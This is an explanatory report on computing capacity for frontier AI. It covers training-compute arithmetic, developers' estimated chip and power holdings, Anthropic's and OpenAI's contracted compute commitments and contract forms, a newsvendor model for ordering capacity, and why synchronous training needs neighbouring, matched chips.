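# Computing capacity as a limit on frontier AI: data centers, shared chips and cloud partners

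## What does training a frontier model require, and how much capacity do developers have?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The largest in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, divisions of much bigger companies; and SpaceX, the rocket company, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Training their models takes enormous calculations, and the machines that do them cost so much and take so long to install that developers arrange for them years ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that produces many of the public estimates of the computing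 power behind AI.

Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September 2026 that finding enough computing power is "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress" (The Indian Express, 2026). Brown's job is to buy computing power, so he is bound to feel the shortage more than most. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) support his premise, concluding in the *International AI Safety Report* that more computing power in a model's initial training still makes it better, though a growing share of the gains comes from techniques that developers apply afterwards.

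AI chips are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. One chip at full load needs roughly a kilowatt of electricity, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Analysts still count computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000. A cluster is a group of chips on a fast shared network, so that they can work on one job.

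Developers divide their chips among training runs, research and inference, so they can give only part of their total to any one run. A training run is one continuous job that produces or improves a model, often on many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments rather than final training runs, and inference means running a finished model to answer users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing power about evenly between inference and model development, and that in 2024 experiments took more of the development share than final training runs did.

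### How large a training run is

Analysts measure a run by the number of arithmetic operations in it, each a single addition or multiplication. Developers seldom publish that number. Outsiders therefore estimate it, either by counting the operations that the model's design and data imply or by working from the hardware. For the hardware method, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give a simple product:

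operations in a run = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum, in operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that maximum the job achieves. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, because chips lose time waiting for memory and the network.

An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them have a theoretical peak of about 10²⁰. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²⁶ over a 90-day run (about 7.8 million seconds).

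The 90-day run above is large but no longer unusual. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. By comparison, the developer of iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI applies the same formula at 30% utilisation to get about 8 × 10²¹ operations. The 90-day run is about 38,000 times larger.

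The total computation in a training run is proportional to the number of chips, the running time and the utilisation. Halving the cluster from 100,000 chips to 50,000 reduces the output of a 90-day run to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and the smaller cluster would need 180 days to reach the original total. Running all 100,000 chips for only 45 days also yields about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and completing the full run in that time would require 200,000 chips. If utilisation falls from 40% to 30%, the original 90-day run takes 120 days.

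In principle, a developer can make up for having fewer chips by training for longer, so a shortage may mean a later or smaller model rather than none. In practice the trade is not quite one for one, because utilisation changes with the size and layout of the cluster. Estimates of training compute are also imprecise. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" when it expects the true value to be within a factor of three either way, and it may use that label when utilisation is the only input it had to guess.

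Developers have been training frontier models on more and faster chips, and for longer. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's finding that the number of operations used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also relays a breakdown for frontier models since 2018, with growth of about 1.7 times a year from more chips, 1.5 times from longer runs and 1.4 times from faster chips. Together these come to about 3.6 times a year, not five, presumably because the two figures cover different years and models. The increase in chips is the largest factor, and more chips need more electricity.

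### From chips to gigawatts

Companies usually state a site's capacity, the computing power it can supply, in units of electrical power, either megawatts (MW, millions of watts) or gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts). Builders design a data center around its power supply and cooling, which stay in place when newer chips replace the old ones. Power is also often the only figure available. Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

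In May 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Dividing the power by the number of chips gives about 1,360 watts per chip. SpaceX counted over 222,000 chips, a mix of H100s, H200s and the newer GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*.

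An H100 draws at most 700 watts. The rest of the power goes to the server around it, the cooling and the rest of the building. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 for the server and by another 1.08 for the facility (its 2025 value), which gives 303 MW for 220,000 H100s. This is close to Anthropic's figure, partly by luck, since some of the chips are GB200s, which draw more. At the Colossus 1 ratio, 1 GW runs about 730,000 chips, and the 100,000-chip run above would take about 136 MW, a little under half of the site's power.

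The amount of computing a gigawatt supports depends on the chips it powers. Analysts therefore measure capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 with its share of server and other computing equipment draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. One gigawatt of computing equipment therefore provides about 690,000 H100-equivalents with H100s and about 1.2 million with GB200s, so a developer with the newer chips can have nearly three quarters more computing speed for the same power.

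Companies also do not always specify what their power figures cover. Some quote IT power, which is the power used by the computing equipment alone. Others quote gross power, which includes cooling and losses. Epoch AI takes gross power to be 1.1 to 1.7 times IT power.

### Contracted and delivered capacity

Developers depend on several other parties for computing capacity. A company such as Nvidia designs the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. A cloud company (Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle) buys the chips, installs them and rents out the computing power. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, do the same. A site builder puts up the data center; TeraWulf and Hut 8, both former cryptocurrency miners, do this for Anthropic. A utility supplies electricity and a connection to the grid, unless the site generates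 its own power. Lenders, mostly banks and private credit firms, finance much of this. The roles often overlap. Google designs chips, rents them out and trains models that compete with those of its cloud customers, and SpaceX owns Colossus and trains models there. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has begun buying chips directly, for sites that other companies will build and run.

With so many hands involved, a signed agreement can be a long way from a working cluster. Contracted capacity is what a supplier has promised. Delivered capacity is what has power, chips and a working network today. When Anthropic announced the Colossus deal it also listed an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 GW, of which nearly 1 GW would arrive by the end of 2026, and one with Google and Broadcom for 5 GW, none of it before 2027. Adding Colossus 1 gives a little over 10 GW under contract, and about 1.3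 GW of that due within the year. (Two further deals on the list carried only a dollar value.)

OpenAI's announcements need to be read the same way. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The campus has more than five times all the capacity OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025. In November it signed a six-year deal with the neocloud TensorWave for 457 MW of AMD chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). The first chips should become available in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028, according to the Russian-language ServerNews (*OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*).

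Some widely quoted gigawatt figures refer to capacity that no one has contracted for. On 18 November Musk said that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 GW from SpaceX, but IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reported that no order existed. Chips that have left the factory may also not be installed yet. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

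### What the leading developers have

The latest comparable figures for all five large American developers are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the capacity each had in use, excluding what its parent company rented to others or kept for other purposes.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% range | What the estimate starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's own power figure |
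| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceX (then xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mainly the two Colossus sites |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power over time: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. These figures are for delivered power, and probably for IT power (Epoch AI gives this a 90% chance). Epoch AI also checked the end-of-2025 figure using OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for that year and the going price of a chip-hour. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, against 1.74 million from the power figure. The two methods have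 different weaknesses, so their close agreement is decent evidence that the estimates are about right.

Anthropic's 1.4 GW is a less certain number. It comes from a memo in which OpenAI boasted to investors that it was pulling ahead of Anthropic. Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* describes the memo, which Bloomberg made public. The memo gives Anthropic about three quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations, including that Anthropic's growth came late in the year and that its Amazon and Google chips cost less than Nvidia's. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a second Amazon site in Mississippi may have added 200,000. Anthropic also rents many other chips, so a total above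 one million H100-equivalents looks plausible even if OpenAI's estimate is somewhat off.

Google and Meta pose a different problem because outsiders don't know how each parent company divides its chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other company, and Epoch AI assumes that about 3.4 million were running. Google's parent, Alphabet, has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning capacity went to Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, which makes 46% of the running total, or about 1.6 million. It says this estimate involves "significant guesswork". Meta's case is similar. It had about 1.7 million running, of which perhaps half went to Superintelligence Labs and most of the rest to the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and it also rented a small amount of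 capacity. At roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, which is about what Epoch AI derives for recent Nvidia and Google chips, DeepMind had something like 1.6 GW and Meta's lab about 1 GW. Neither company has confirmed these converted figures.

The figures for 2026 are newer but less certain. The Indian Express cites two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans who expected the company to have more than 3.5 GW this year and to aim for double that in 2027. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary that draws on The Information, gives 5 GW for 2026 and 9.5 GW for 2027. Third-party forecasts that Epoch AI collected in May put Anthropic and OpenAI at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of the year. All of these are expectations. The gap between 3.5 and 5 GW may come from some sources counting contracted power and others delivered power, or some counting gross power and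 others IT power, but this is unclear from the sources. Anthropic's spending rose from around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to nearly $10 billion in the third (the latter figure is from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). This growth is compatible with either capacity figure, particularly as Anthropic may be paying a premium for Colossus.

SpaceX reported 1.7 GW of nameplate capacity, the rated maximum of its equipment, on 30 September 2026. Its finance chief expected nearly 2.2 GW by the end of October and 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year, but as of 24 November the company had not said whether it had met the October target, IBTimes UK reports. Epoch AI's outside estimate for early November, which gives some idea of what is actually running, is about 1.11 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, the newer and larger site. By that estimate, Colossus 2 is the largest AI data center in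 the world. iXBT relayed the Epoch AI data in Russian in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026).

SpaceX does not use all of this capacity for its own models. In the share-offering document that Willison (2026) quotes, the company described training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while giving Anthropic access to capacity at both sites. The chips Anthropic rents there are presumably counted in both SpaceX's 1.7 GW and Anthropic's 3.5 GW, so adding up the developers' totals for 2026 would count them twice.

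## How do developers obtain capacity, and what do they commit to?

Chips have to be paid for before they bring in revenue, so developers and their suppliers agree by contract who buys them, who borrows the money, and who takes the loss if they stand idle. Anthropic's contracts are the best documented because it published a prospectus on 26 October 2026, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. It amended the prospectus several times before its shares began trading in November. OpenAI has made no public filing, so outsiders know much less about its terms.

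### Forms of supply

In an ordinary cloud contract, the cloud company owns the chips and carries any debt used to buy them, and the developer pays for what it uses. If the developer stops, the cloud company has to find another customer or absorb the loss, so it charges more for short commitments. Anthropic buys capacity this way when demand exceeds its reservations, and it told investors that such capacity "typically carries a higher cost per unit", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic's SpaceX agreements will become similar in early 2027, when either side gains the right to leave on 90 days' notice.

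Most of the big cloud deals are take-or-pay, meaning the developer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. The cloud company still owns the chips and carries the debt, but the developer bears the cost of idle capacity. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If it spends less, it has to pay the difference (Mint's *Explained*). Anthropic described its Google contract the same way in a confidential draft of its prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference" (CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). It can leave either contract only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. These commitments let the supplier build with a customer already secured.

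A developer can also lease a whole site. The landlord finds the land, arranges the power connection and borrows to construct the building. The tenant usually supplies the chips, which it may own or rent from another company. TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner, has leased about 401 MW in Kentucky to Anthropic on a 20-year term, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) compares Anthropic to a store chain that signs a lease before the mall exists, so that the mall's developer can use the lease to get a bank loan. The tenant pays rent whether or not it uses the building. It may also pay for power. Some of Anthropic's power and data center arrangements run for 20 years, with annual price increases and no cap on the fuel costs Anthropic bears. One of its chip leases,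 from Broadcom, runs for five years, so a site could go through four generations of leased chips before its power contract ends.

In the largest recent deals, a special-purpose company stands between the lenders and the developer. It exists only to hold one set of assets and the loans against them. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal of this kind, which Broadcom's partners announced on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and leases them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. Anthropic doesn't own the chips and didn't borrow the money, but it owes the rent even if the chips stand idle.

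An earlier vehicle, which Apollo and Blackstone financed with about $35 billion, works the same way. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the vehicle's backers intended to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. This matters less to an investor than it sounds, because a developer that cannot cancel a lease has much the same burden as a borrower.

Anthropic combines the last two forms in a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners secure the land and power, build the data center and run it. Anthropic leases the site and, separately, the chips. Global Data Center Hub quotes the stated aim as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are chips). Anthropic can choose among four families of chip when a building is nearly ready, rather than years before. The first such site opened in 2026, and the neocloud Fluidstack develops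 and operates sites for the programme. Because there is no cloud company in between, nobody else has promised to find a use for spare capacity, and Anthropic bears almost all the risk of it sitting idle.

Anthropic has also begun to buy some chips outright, but it can't have bought many by mid-2026, because it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. By comparison, at the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

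### Ramp schedules and guarantors

A large site opens in stages, and payments usually rise as capacity arrives. The contract sets the dates for each block of capacity and fee increase in a ramp schedule. SpaceX's first agreement with Anthropic set a price of $1.25 billion a month, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online, as Willison quotes it. After further agreements, the fee will reach about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Nscale, a British neocloud, can bill Anthropic only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

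Headline totals are a poor guide to annual bills. Anthropic's latest commitments total $900.9 billion. Of that, $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. Payments between October 2027 and the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic was spending at a rate of roughly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

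Lenders also want to know who pays if the developer cannot. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, as the newsletter thezvi notes, so a stronger company often has to guarantee its commitments. Broadcom is the guarantor in the $63 billion deal. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom has agreed to cover the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which cites Fortune. If $50 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $13.75 billion. Broadcom's maximum exposure is about $43 billion, almost exactly the size of the senior loans, which the vehicle must repay first.

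Resale value is a concern because Broadcom supplies Google's TPUs, which fewer customers can use than Nvidia's GPUs. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that this makes them harder to lease again. Besides its guarantee to the lenders, Broadcom has agreed to lend to Anthropic. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may cover up to $42 billion of its quarterly lease payments by issuing convertible notes to Broadcom, which are loans that can turn into shares. The interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would face losses on both the guarantee and the notes.

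Developers sometimes act as guarantors themselves. Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of a power contract held by one of its data center providers.

### Anthropic's commitments by supplier

The amounts below come from IBTimes UK's report on the latest version of the prospectus, except for Fluidstack's. That amount comes from The Indian Express, which doesn't tie it to the filing. Most of the terms come from Tom's Hardware's report on the October version.

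| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Amount | Term | If Anthropic does not need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased TPUs | About $161.2 billion, excluding interest | Five-year leases | Pays the rent |
| Google | Cloud capacity on TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Pays the minimum |
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
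| Amazon | Cloud capacity, including Trainium chips | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Pays the minimum |
| Fluidstack | Data centers built and run for Anthropic | $50 billion | Not reported | Not reported |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity on Nvidia chips | $47.2–49.2 billion | To May 2033 | Pays the minimum |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Pays for what Nscale delivers |
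| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Pays, unless Lambda fails to secure its site or misses delivery dates |

The Google and Amazon figures are minimums, while the SpaceX figure is a maximum, and Anthropic can back out of most of it. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tracker of signed contracts, counts $671.5 billion for Anthropic and marks $441.7 billion of it as non-cancelable. The non-cancelable amount equals the sum of the Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft rows, using Microsoft's upper figure.

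### Why the published totals differ

Press figures for Anthropic's total commitments ranged from $417 billion to $900.9 billion within about six weeks. Anthropic signed new deals in that time, but most of the difference comes from what each figure includes.

| Total | Published | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Six partners named in the confidential draft |
| $417 billion | 26 October | Agreements that start in 2026 and 2027 |
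| $542–567 billion | 26 October | The $417 billion plus an estimate for TPUs in 2028–31 |
| $782–807 billion | After 26 October | Nine deals in the public filing, adding floors, ceilings and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Early November | All purchase commitments and leases at 30 September, running to 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same measure in a later amendment |

In the draft that Reuters saw, and CNA published, Anthropic listed $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for Broadcom's leases, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX and about $20 billion for AMD chips. These add up to $518.2 billion. Without SpaceX and AMD, the total is $413.7 billion, or 80%, which matches the share that Reuters described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. In the public filing a month later, the SpaceX ceiling had risen to $120.5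 billion and the Microsoft minimum to $44.9 billion.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion of agreements on 31 December 2025. That date cannot be right, because Global Data Center Hub reports that at the end of 2025 Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun, about $105 billion in all. The $417 billion probably covers agreements that Anthropic signed later. Forlini reaches the $542–567 billion total by adding $125–150 billion for TPU capacity that Google and other providers are due to deliver between 2028 and 2031. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) also reports the $125–150 billion estimate.

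Anthropic left its own total blank in October, but an amended filing in early November put its "aggregate committed spend" at about $895.4 billion, substantially all of it for compute and infrastructure (Financial Express). Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the next amendment, on 10 November, raised this to $900.9 billion. A larger Microsoft contract accounts for at least $2.3 billion of the $5.5 billion increase.

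The seven suppliers in the table other than Fluidstack account for about $646 billion at their listed amounts. At least $255 billion of the final total is therefore owed to others, probably including Fluidstack. None of the seven suppliers' contracts extends beyond 2036, but the total includes commitments through 2045, so much of the remainder is presumably long leases on sites and power.

Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, a reprint from Barron's, reports another $150–175 billion of arrangements without fixed dollar commitments, which the $900.9 billion excludes. The future TPU capacity appears to be among them, since Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic kept that estimate out of its commitments table. The $542–567 billion includes this capacity, so it is not simply a part of the $900.9 billion.

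### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said that the company had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on 30 GW of computing capacity. In February 2026, an unnamed person told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was now telling investors to expect about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. Reuters reported the same figure from its own source in *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026).

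The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $1.4 trillion was for "the coming years", with no end date, while the $600 billion stops at 2030. OpenAI also kept its capacity target. In April it told investors that it planned to have 30 GW by 2030, according to Parekh, who puts the cost of building one gigawatt at $50 billion or more. At that rate, 30 GW would cost at least $1.5 trillion. OpenAI can reach that level on $600 billion only if other companies pay for most of the construction and it repays them through rent, much of it after 2030.

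By July OpenAI had raised its February projection of $600 billion in computing spending to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A company presentation from the same month, seen by the Financial Times, gave a figure of about $856 billion. Some of that 43% increase over February may be a change of definition, because the February figure covered compute and the July one covered "computing power and infrastructure" (Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The presentation also forecast $840 billion of revenue over the same five years, slightly less than the projected spending on computing (CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026)).

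These are spending plans, whereas Anthropic's $900.9 billion is a sum of signed agreements. On the AIStockWire tracker, signed contracts total $730.4 billion for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, put OpenAI's largest contracts at about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. They estimate that the disclosed contracts will cost OpenAI $614 billion by the end of 2030 if every site opens on schedule, and less if some are late, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, a report in Chinese. Anthropic's figure to the same date is $451.6 billion. OpenAI has therefore committed more through 2030, though the gap is smaller than in the headline forecasts. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published exit terms, so it is unknown how much of this spending it could cancel.

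### Why developers must choose years ahead

Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and buildings and electricity even earlier. The capacity it used in the spring of 2026 was mostly the result of decisions made in late 2024 and the first half of 2025. Its revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Few people ordering capacity in early 2025 would have risked the company on a forecast of that much growth.

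Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the problem a "cone of uncertainty" at the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025. "Because the cone is so wide," he said, "it's hard to avoid making a mistake." Anthropic had just made one. When its coding tool became a hit, the company lacked the capacity to serve everyone, so it limited free use and raised some prices, The Indian Express reports. Around the time of Amodei's remark, it was telling investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. Nine months later, The Information's tally of the company's announced deals, relayed by Parekh, came to $517 billion over a longer period.

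Developers can also buy too much capacity, and long contracts make that mistake hard to undo. Anthropic's customers have no matching obligation to keep buying from it. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

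### How much to buy

Operations researchers know this as the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose that a unit of capacity costs c whether or not the developer uses it, and earns p in revenue if customers need it. A developer that has already ordered Q units is considering one more. The extra unit costs c for certain and earns p only if demand turns out to be above Q, so it is worth ordering as long as

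p × (probability that demand exceeds Q) > c

The developer should stop adding capacity when the probability that demand exceeds Q has fallen to c/p. The probability that demand stays below Q is then 1 − c/p, or (p − c)/p.

Anthropic earned about $2 of revenue for each $1 of compute in the second quarter of 2026. At that ratio, a developer should buy enough capacity for its median forecast, which gives it at least an even chance of meeting all demand. For example, a developer might think demand is equally likely to be 2, 3, 5, 8 or 14 GW. Buying 5 GW would bring an expected revenue of 8 times the cost of one gigawatt and an expected profit of 3 times that cost. In the same units, the expected profit would be 2.6 for 3 GW and 2.4 for 8 GW. Buying 6.4 GW, the average of the five forecasts, would be too much and would bring a profit of about 2.7. If each unit of compute earned three times its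 cost, the developer should buy enough for at least a two-thirds chance of meeting all demand, which here means 8 GW.

The rule is sensitive to p, and an average like "$2 per $1" is a poor guide to p. Since c/p is compute's share of revenue, the rule can be applied to Anthropic's accounts quarter by quarter. Compute was 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 58% in the third, according to Observer, so the recommended order falls from the 52nd percentile of forecast demand to the 42nd. In early 2025 compute was 251% of revenue, so under the rule Anthropic would have bought nothing just before its revenue grew fourteenfold.

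The mistake is counting all compute as if it served customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, less than a third of its compute bill, and this supported $16.3 billion of revenue. By this narrower measure, each dollar brought in almost $7, and the rule gives roughly the 85th percentile. This measure is too generous, because a developer that stopped training new models would soon lose its customers. Training and research earn revenue later, through better models, and nobody can observe that return when placing the order. The true p lies somewhere between the two measures, and the rule doesn't determine where.

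Training also reduces the loss from spare capacity, because chips that customers don't need can usually run experiments or extend a training run. If that work is worth v per unit, the developer loses only c − v on each unit it over-orders, and the rule becomes (p − c)/(p − v). With p = 2, c = 1 and v = 0.5, the developer should buy up to the 67th percentile of demand instead of the median.

Short-term rental reduces how much a developer should order in advance. A developer that can make up a shortfall at 1.5 times the contract price loses only 0.5 on each missing unit, rather than the full profit of 1. If it has no other use for spare chips, it should then order only to the 33rd percentile. This requires chips to be available for rent, which Anthropic could not count on in 2025. The market may be loosening, since The Information, which published *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion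 This Year* (2026), also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates in December 2026. Lower rental rates would reduce the loss from ordering too little, but also the amount a developer could recover from long leases it no longer needs.

The rule also assumes that a developer orders once and that the order does not affect forecast demand. In practice, developers buy in stages, and Anthropic Direct exists partly to put off the choice of chips. A shortage can also reduce later demand, because customers who hit usage limits may go to a rival and not come back, which is a reason to order more than the rule gives.

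The risk of bankruptcy is a reason to order less. The formula maximises average profit, so it gives a $50 billion loss the same weight as a $50 billion gain, though a developer may not survive the loss. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, about twice what falls due in the following year. After that, it depends on sales it has not yet made. According to Kahn, its contracts with customers in June covered only about $10.8 billion of future revenue.

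## Why can the chips in one facility not be divided or pooled freely?

Chips are roughly interchangeable for inference, because a small group of them can answer a user without the rest of the facility. In a training run, tens of thousands of chips work on one calculation and exchange results every few seconds, so how much a chip adds depends on the other chips in the run and on the cables and switches between them. Contracts price capacity in dollars and gigawatts, which don't reflect these differences.

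### One step of synchronous training

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes a little at a time. A frontier model is too big for one chip's memory, so engineers split it over a group of chips, often thousands, that together hold one full copy, or replica. Each replica gets its own share of the training text. Its chips predict the text and calculate gradients, the proposed changes to each parameter that would improve the predictions. The replicas then exchange gradients and add them up, and every chip uses the same total to update its part of the model. Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that all chips finish each step together before the next one begins.

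Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a test at Meta with about 98,000 H100 chips in 12 replicas of 8,192. A step took about 20 seconds. In ordinary synchronous training no chip can start a new step until the last one has finished, so

step time = computing time of the slowest chip + communication time

Good software overlaps some of the communication with the computing, which makes the real time somewhat shorter.

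Suppose a cluster has 50,000 older chips and 50,000 newer ones that are twice as fast, and every chip gets an equal share of the work. If the older chips need 10 seconds for their share, the newer ones finish in 5 seconds and then sit idle. With 2 seconds of communication, the step takes 12 seconds. If the newer chips did all the work themselves, each would need 10 seconds for its doubled share and the step would still take 12 seconds, so adding the older chips doesn't make it any faster.

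The developer can shorten the step by giving the newer chips twice as much work as the older ones. All the chips then compute for about 6.7 seconds, and the full step takes about 8.7 seconds. This requires software that can balance work between two kinds of chip, and enough memory on the newer chips for their larger share. Colossus 1 mixes chip generations in this way.

A single bad chip can have a similar effect. If one chip out of 100,000 overheats and runs at half speed, it needs 20 seconds instead of 10, and every chip's step goes from 12 seconds to 22. Operators therefore work hard to find slow chips. Meta's diagnostic tool collects data from every chip in a run every 5 to 20 seconds. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

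This waiting is part of why large runs typically reach only 30 to 50% utilisation. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached 55.2% on 12,288 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults. In Meta's test, each chip performed about 450 trillion operations a second, around 45% of an H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. That speed was measured while the run was going and doesn't account for time lost to breakdowns.

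### Why a tenant needs a block of neighbouring chips

Communication time depends on where the chips are. In Nvidia's GB300 system, the 72 chips in a rack share a network that gives each chip 0.9 terabytes a second in each direction. Beyond the rack, each chip has 0.1 terabytes a second each way, about a ninth as much. Delay also grows with distance. In Meta's cluster, a message to another rack in the same zone of a building takes 7 times as long as one within the rack. A message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and one to another building takes 30 times as long. The links between zones can also carry only about a third of what the chips could send at full speed.

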